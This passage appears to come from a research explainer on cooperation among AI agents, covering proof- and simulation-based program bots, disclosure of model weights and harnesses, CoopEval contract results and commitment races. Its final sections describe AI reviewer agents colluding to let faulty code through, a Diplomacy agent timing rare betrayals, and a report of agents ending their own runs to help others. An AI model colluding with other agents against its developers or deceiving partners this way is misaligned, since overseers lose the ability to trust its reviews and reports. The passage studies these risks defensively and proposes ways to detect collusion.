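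### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues replace the comparison with a search for a proof. Their program, FairBot, works hard if it finds a proof that the other program will work hard against it, and otherwise it slacks. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot, because it works hard only against programs that do the same.

When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's. Both working hard and both slacking seem equally consistent with this. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, settles which one happens. Under the theorem, if a proof system can prove "if there is a proof of *X*, then *X* is true", it can also prove *X*.

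Let *S* mean "Susan's program works hard" and *R* mean "Roberto's program works hard". The argument then goes as follows:

1. Susan's code ensures that if there is a proof of *R*, then *S* is true. Roberto's code ensures that if there is a proof of *S*, then *R* is true.
2. Anyone with a proof of "*S* and *R*" could derive a proof of each part.
3. So if there is a proof of "*S* and *R*", both programs will work hard, and "*S* and *R*" is true.
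4. The proof system can work through steps 1 to 3 itself, because it has both programs' code.
5. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "*S* and *R*".
6. Both programs find what they need and work hard.

The theorem's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let *L* be the sentence "if there is a proof of *L*, then *X* is true". Suppose there is a proof of *L*. The system can then prove that this proof exists, and combining the two proofs gives a proof of *X*. By the theorem's assumption, *X* is then true. So if there is a proof of *L*, then *X* is true, which is what *L* states. The system has therefore proved *L*, and *X* follows.

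FairBot also works hard against a program that always works hard, although it could get 8 instead of 7 by slacking. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which additionally requires a proof that the other program would slack against one that always slacks. The programs behave as follows:

| Program | Against an exact copy | Against a rewritten copy | Against one that always works hard | Against one that always slacks |
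|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Works hard | Slacks | Slacks | Slacks |
| FairBot | Works hard | Works hard | Works hard | Slacks |
| PrudentBot | Works hard | Works hard | Slacks | Slacks |

FairBot and PrudentBot are also designed for agents with competing goals. A builder whose agents share a goal doesn't need PrudentBot's extra condition, which only helps one agent take advantage of another.

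A real program can only search for proofs up to some maximum length. Two FairBots still cooperate if that maximum is high enough, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) checks results about such limited programs in Lean. But searching through all proofs up to a useful length can take far too long. The outcomes can also be surprising. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) gives examples of programs that cooperate when one would expect them to slack against each other, and of others that do the reverse.

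### Cooperation by simulation

Susan's program could instead run Roberto's program and copy its choice. But if Roberto's program does the same, each one keeps running the other and neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this by having the program occasionally work hard without looking:

```python
def grounded_fair_bot(other):
    if random.random() < 0.05:
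        return "high effort"
    return other(grounded_fair_bot)
```

When two of these programs meet, each simulation has a 5% chance of ending the chain. The last program in the chain works hard, the program that simulated it copies that choice, and so on back to the first. The chain contains 20 program runs on average. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

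Roberto can't gain by submitting a program that slacks. In this game, high effort costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. If Roberto's program works hard with probability *h*, Susan's works hard with probability 0.05 + 0.95*h*. He therefore gets

6 − *h* + 2(0.05 + 0.95*h*) = 6.1 + 0.9*h*,

which is highest, at 7, when his program always works hard. The same holds for any chance of working hard without looking that is below one half.

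Susan risks little, because against a program that always slacks, hers works hard 5% of the time and loses 0.05 on average. Lowering the 5% would reduce this loss but lengthen the chain of simulations. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* lists long running times as a drawback of the method. With three players, each program would have to simulate the other two, and each of those would simulate two in turn. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that the number of simulations can then grow without end.

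### What disclosure shows about a neural network

These methods work because the published code determines what the player does. A language-model agent also has code that a person can read, but its choices come from the model's weights, which are billions of numbers. At present nobody can read those numbers and prove that a large model will keep a promise in every situation. What a partner can learn depends on what the developer discloses:

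| Disclosed | What the partner can learn | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Harness code | Which actions the software blocks or carries out automatically | What the model will choose among the actions left open |
| Prompt | What the developer told the agent to do | Whether the agent will obey |
| Model weights | How often a copy keeps its promises in tests | How it behaves in situations nobody tested |
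| Access by queries only | How the model answers the partner's questions | Whether the same model will do the real work |

Even an exact copy may act differently from the original, because models usually choose their words partly at random and the original may have other messages in its prompt. The developer could also change the agent after the inspection, as *Conditional Recall* warns. Remote attestation can show which files a computer is running, but not what the model in those files will do.

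The harness is therefore the most useful part to disclose. If its code merges `load_user` only when `test_missing_user` passes, B can rely on that rule without knowing anything about A's model.

Duclaux and colleagues studied what happens when programs know only part of each other's code. In their model, a program receives a list of programs its opponent might be running, with a probability for each. Disclosure is full if the list always names the right program, and effectively absent if the list is the same whatever the opponent submits. In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more information allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and also led to more cooperation when successful programs spread through a population.

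Language models may cooperate on much weaker grounds than a commitment. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes experiments in which researchers told models how similar they were to their partners. Cooperation generally rose with the reported similarity. But it made little difference whether the similarity score came from a meaningful test or was arbitrary, and the models tended to overestimate their similarity to others. A partner's claim to run the same model is therefore no substitute for a commitment.

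### Models that write and read programs

A language model could avoid some of these problems by writing a short program that acts in its place. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models can understand such programs. They showed models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84% when random strings replaced every name in the code. Newer models would probably do better, but nobody had written these strategies to mislead a reader.

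Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. The agents rewrote their programs in each of ten stages after seeing their opponent's previous version. Those instructed to deceive when it would help did not score much higher than their opponents. In a simulated population where successful types of agent spread, both cooperative and deceptive agents could survive in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complex coin-collecting game, agents told only to maximise their score displaced both.

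This is only weak evidence that disclosure makes agents cooperate. The programs played ten rounds in each stage, so they could reward and punish each other without reading any code. They analysed their opponent's code most in the first stage and soon relied mainly on its past moves. A single-round game would test disclosure better.

### Comparing ways to sustain cooperation

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several mechanisms on the same models and games. Six models played the prisoner's dilemma and three other games in which each player gains by exploiting the others. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in total. In some versions they played repeatedly with the same partner, or with changing partners whose past behaviour they could see. The two other mechanisms bind the players:

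- With a **mediator**, a player can hand its decision to a program that everyone has read. The program might cooperate for all players if all of them delegate, and otherwise slack for those who did.
- With a **contract**, players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does, such as the fine in Susan and Roberto's game.

Each player proposed a mediator or contract, and the players voted to select one. A contract took effect only if everyone then accepted it. In the table, 0 is the payoff when nobody cooperates and 1 is the payoff when everybody does. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which the more successful models spread.

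| Mechanism | Average score | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Changing partners, with a long history | 0.23 | not measured |
| Changing partners, with a short history | 0.32 | not measured |
| Same partner repeatedly | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts and mediators worked best at first, but repetition worked nearly as well once the models that did badly had become rare. A mediator is similar to CliqueBot, except that the players share one program, so cooperation can't fail because two copies differ by a stray space.

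The mechanisms differed this much even though Tewolde and colleagues proved that cooperation can be an equilibrium under each of them. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium, so the models still have to find the cooperative one. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that this is easier with contracts because contracts make the new incentives explicit, whereas a model given its partner's history has to interpret it for itself.

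In the experiment, software enforced every contract perfectly and at no cost. The results therefore show that models can choose and accept good contracts, but they don't show that anyone could detect a breach in real work. The gains were uneven. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than the payoff for full cooperation, because other players paid it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 0.56. Tewolde adds that the study tested only one or two versions of each mechanism, so other versions could produce a different ranking.

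### Earlier experiments with sanctions and contracts

Researchers had studied both punishment and contracts before language models could negotiate them. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) reports a DeepMind experiment with Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory but need one another's help. When all agreements were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not. Once agreements were no longer binding, agents that broke them for gain won two to three times as often as agents that always kept them.

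The researchers then added agents that punished anyone who broke an agreement with them. For the rest of the game, these agents gave as much weight to reducing the offender's chance of winning as to improving their own. When the punishing agents were in the majority, they won more often than the agents that broke agreements.

Finally, the researchers optimised an agent's timing so that it would break agreements only when it had much to gain and the others were too weak to retaliate. It kept at least 99.7% of its agreements and still won slightly more often than the agents that punished, by 1.0% or 1.7% depending on the negotiation rules. It usually waited until late in the game to break an agreement. A test that only counted broken promises would rate this agent as almost perfectly reliable. Deposits should therefore be large enough to cover what an agent could gain at the most tempting moment,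 not just in an average round.

Punishment in Diplomacy also disadvantaged the agents that carried it out, so they had some incentive to stop. A deposit avoids this problem because its holder can keep the money. Reputation and punishment depend on recognising an offender, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that an agent can return under a new identity.

Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts on agents that learned by trial and error. In one game, apples grow only if someone cleans a nearby river, but cleaning earns nothing. Agents that learned separately did badly because they all preferred to eat apples. With contracts, an agent could offer to pay others for each piece of waste they removed. In this and the other complex games, agents trained with the researchers' method for contracts almost always earned at least as much in total as a single controller trained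 to maximise the group's reward.

The researchers also proved that if one agent makes a single offer and can choose from a wide enough range of contracts, every equilibrium without empty threats gives the group the highest possible total. This is stronger than the CoopEval result, which leaves bad equilibria in place. But the agent making the offer takes the whole gain, because the others will accept anything that leaves them no worse off than before. The guarantee fails if two or more agents can make offers.

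### Racing to commit first

The power to bind oneself can also be a weapon. Suppose that A's and B's changes clash and someone has to rewrite code. If both give way, they share the rewriting. If only one does, it has to do all of it. If both insist, neither change can be merged:

| | B gives way | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives way** | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| **A insists** | 8, 5 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this a game of chicken. Suppose A places a deposit of 10 that it will lose if it gives way. A is now certain to insist, so B does best by giving way, and A gets 8. *Conditional Recall* credits the economist Thomas Schelling with the idea that limiting one's own options can be an advantage. In a shared repository, A can get much the same effect by merging first.

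B has the same opportunity, so both agents have a reason to hurry. If A can't see whether B has already bound itself, and an unbound B would give way, A does better by binding as long as the chance that B is bound is below one sixth. If both reason this way and bind themselves at the same time, they get nothing. An agent that commits early may also know too little to choose a good plan.

One answer is to make commitments conditional. A can publish a program that gives way if it can prove that B's program will too, and insists otherwise. If B sees this program before choosing its own, B gets 7 by submitting a similar program and 0 by submitting one that always insists, so B has no reason to race. A legal contract is a familiar example. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* explains that each side's commitment to honour the contract depends on the other's.

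Conditional commitments do not solve every case. If B has already bound itself to insist, A's program will also insist, and A will get 0 instead of the 5 it could have had by giving way. Two conditional programs can also clash if they demand different divisions of the work. A harness can reduce the problem by enforcing only agreements that both agents have accepted, as CoopEval did with contracts. It should also refuse deposits like A's, though it can't stop a developer from building an agent that never gives way.

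### Binding agreements against other people

Agents can also use a commitment device to cooperate at someone else's expense. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of shops that promise to match any competitor's price. No shop can then win business by charging less, because the others will immediately do the same, so all of them can charge customers as much as a monopolist would.

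Developers face this problem when they use agents to check each other. Suppose A and B review each other's code and each earns a reward for reporting a fault. Both may still be better off if neither reports anything. This is a prisoner's dilemma for the agents, in which "cooperation" means letting bad code through. Duclaux and colleagues treat their finding about transparency as a warning, because agents that know more about each other may find it easier to collude.

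A builder can make collusion harder by limiting what reviewers know about the agents they review, and by having the harness enforce only approved kinds of contract. Agents may still collude without any device to bind them. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports that, during the break-in at Hugging Face, some OpenAI agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others.

Tewolde argues that tests of cooperation should also check who benefits and who is harmed. To test a pair of agents that review code, a builder could plant known faults in the code and count how many the agents report with and without the commitment device. If they report fewer faults with the device, it is helping the agents and harming the developer, even if the agents keep their promises to each other.
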